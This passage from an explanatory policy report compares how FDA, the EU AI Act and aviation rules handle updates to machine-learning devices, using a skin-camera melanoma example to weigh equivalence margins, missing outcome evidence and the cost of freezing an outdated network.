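| Who may stop use? | The clinic or the maker; FDA by legal action | The clinic, which must suspend use if it suspects a risk; the provider; national authorities | The pilot or the operator; EASA by a mandatory order |

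The American guidance is weakest on the first question. It covers what the maker should do about a new camera the maker has chosen, but here the clinic chose it. The label lists the compatible cameras, so a careful buyer would find the problem, but the guidance is addressed to makers and gives the clinic no task. Health Data Management reports that ECRI's Marcus Schabacker has urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. A clinic could put both decisions in its operating procedures, along with a rule that a named person must check the label before anyone connects a new camera.

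Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a clinic that deploys the system and controls its input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty covers the choice of camera, though a small clinic may not have anyone who can judge whether the photographs meet this standard. If the clinic retrains the network itself and the result is a substantial modification, Article 25 makes the clinic the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

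Aviation rules address the hazard earliest. Replacing a part with an identical one counts as maintenance, but fitting a different camera changes the approved design, so someone must show that the old network works with the new camera before the aircraft flies. This closes the three-month gap, but if no approved camera is available, the system has to stay off or the aircraft has to stay on the ground.

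All three arrangements depend on someone recognising that the part is different. If a supplier changes the coating on a lens but keeps the part number, the maintenance record will show an identical replacement and the clinic's label check will pass. A run-time monitor of the images could still detect the change, and its alarm should reopen the hazard entry.

### Limits that are too wide or too narrow

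How strict a plan is depends on the limits it sets. In the skin camera example, the maker must show that a new phone performs equivalently to the original camera, within a margin that the maker chose. Suppose the network detects 90% of melanomas. If the two cameras are equally good, the maker needs about 1,700 melanoma photographs from each for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 3 percentage points. With a margin of 6 points, about 430 from each are enough, but the wider margin could allow a camera with which the network misses 5 more melanomas in every 100.

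Wide limits also increase the number of versions that a regulator approves without seeing. If a maker can adopt five changes in any combination, 32 versions of the device are possible. FDA partly addresses this by recommending a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, and by asking for their combined effect. It can also authorise the device without the plan. The AI Act does not yet have comparable detail, so a European provider and its assessor have to agree on how much a phrase such as "retraining on new data" may cover.

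Other critics find the limits too narrow. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when it applies, and that such foresight is often impossible for a novel system. This is a fair description, but it is hard to see how a regulator could review the safety of a change nobody has thought of. A maker that meets an unforeseen need can still use the ordinary approval route, so the complaint is really about how long that route takes.

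### Performance data that the public cannot see

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials and only three to studies of outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. Evidence that a device helps patients is therefore usually missing before the first update, so a change control plan usually compares each new version with an original whose benefit nobody has measured.

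Regulators can reply that they see more than the public does, since FDA receives a maker's full plan and a provider's monitoring under the AI Act must be available to the authorities. For many diagnostic devices, accuracy is a reasonable substitute for outcomes because there are few steps between the output and treatment. The Thai eye clinics are a reason for caution, because the network's accuracy figure excluded patients with unusable photographs. Makers could publish the rejection rate, the accuracy by site and the date of the last check without revealing how the network works.

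### The cost of keeping an outdated network

A frozen network stays the same while patients, cameras and working methods change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell a frozen network in Europe, although an adaptive one could compensate for such changes. A frozen network can therefore become less accurate while the evidence used to approve it still formally applies.

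With the clinic's new camera, the old network misses 2.4 additional melanomas a month, so about 22 patients would go undiagnosed during a nine-month full review. Suppose the maker instead releases the retrained network at once, with a 10% chance of a serious fault that causes 8 additional missed melanomas a month and goes unnoticed for three months. The expected number of additional missed melanomas is then 2.4. On these rough figures, a quick update under a plan is far better than a long wait.

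The result depends on the assumption that the clinic keeps using the old network with the new camera. A clinic that can borrow a compatible camera, or send its photographs to a dermatologist, loses few patients by waiting. Waiting also does little harm on an aircraft if the crew can switch off the traffic-spotting network and keep looking out of the window. Freezing a network does little harm where a good fallback exists, but much more where people have come to depend on the network and have no adequate substitute. Good fallbacks are more common in aviation, where designers have to provide for the loss of a system.

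The balance also changes with the size of the possible harm. A faulty update to an aircraft's controls could kill everyone on board before monitoring revealed a trend, so even a small chance of a fault can outweigh months of slightly worse performance.

Freezing a network's weights makes its behaviour repeatable, so engineers can retest the same network later, but it may not help the crew understand the network's decisions. This leaves one objection unanswered. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions.
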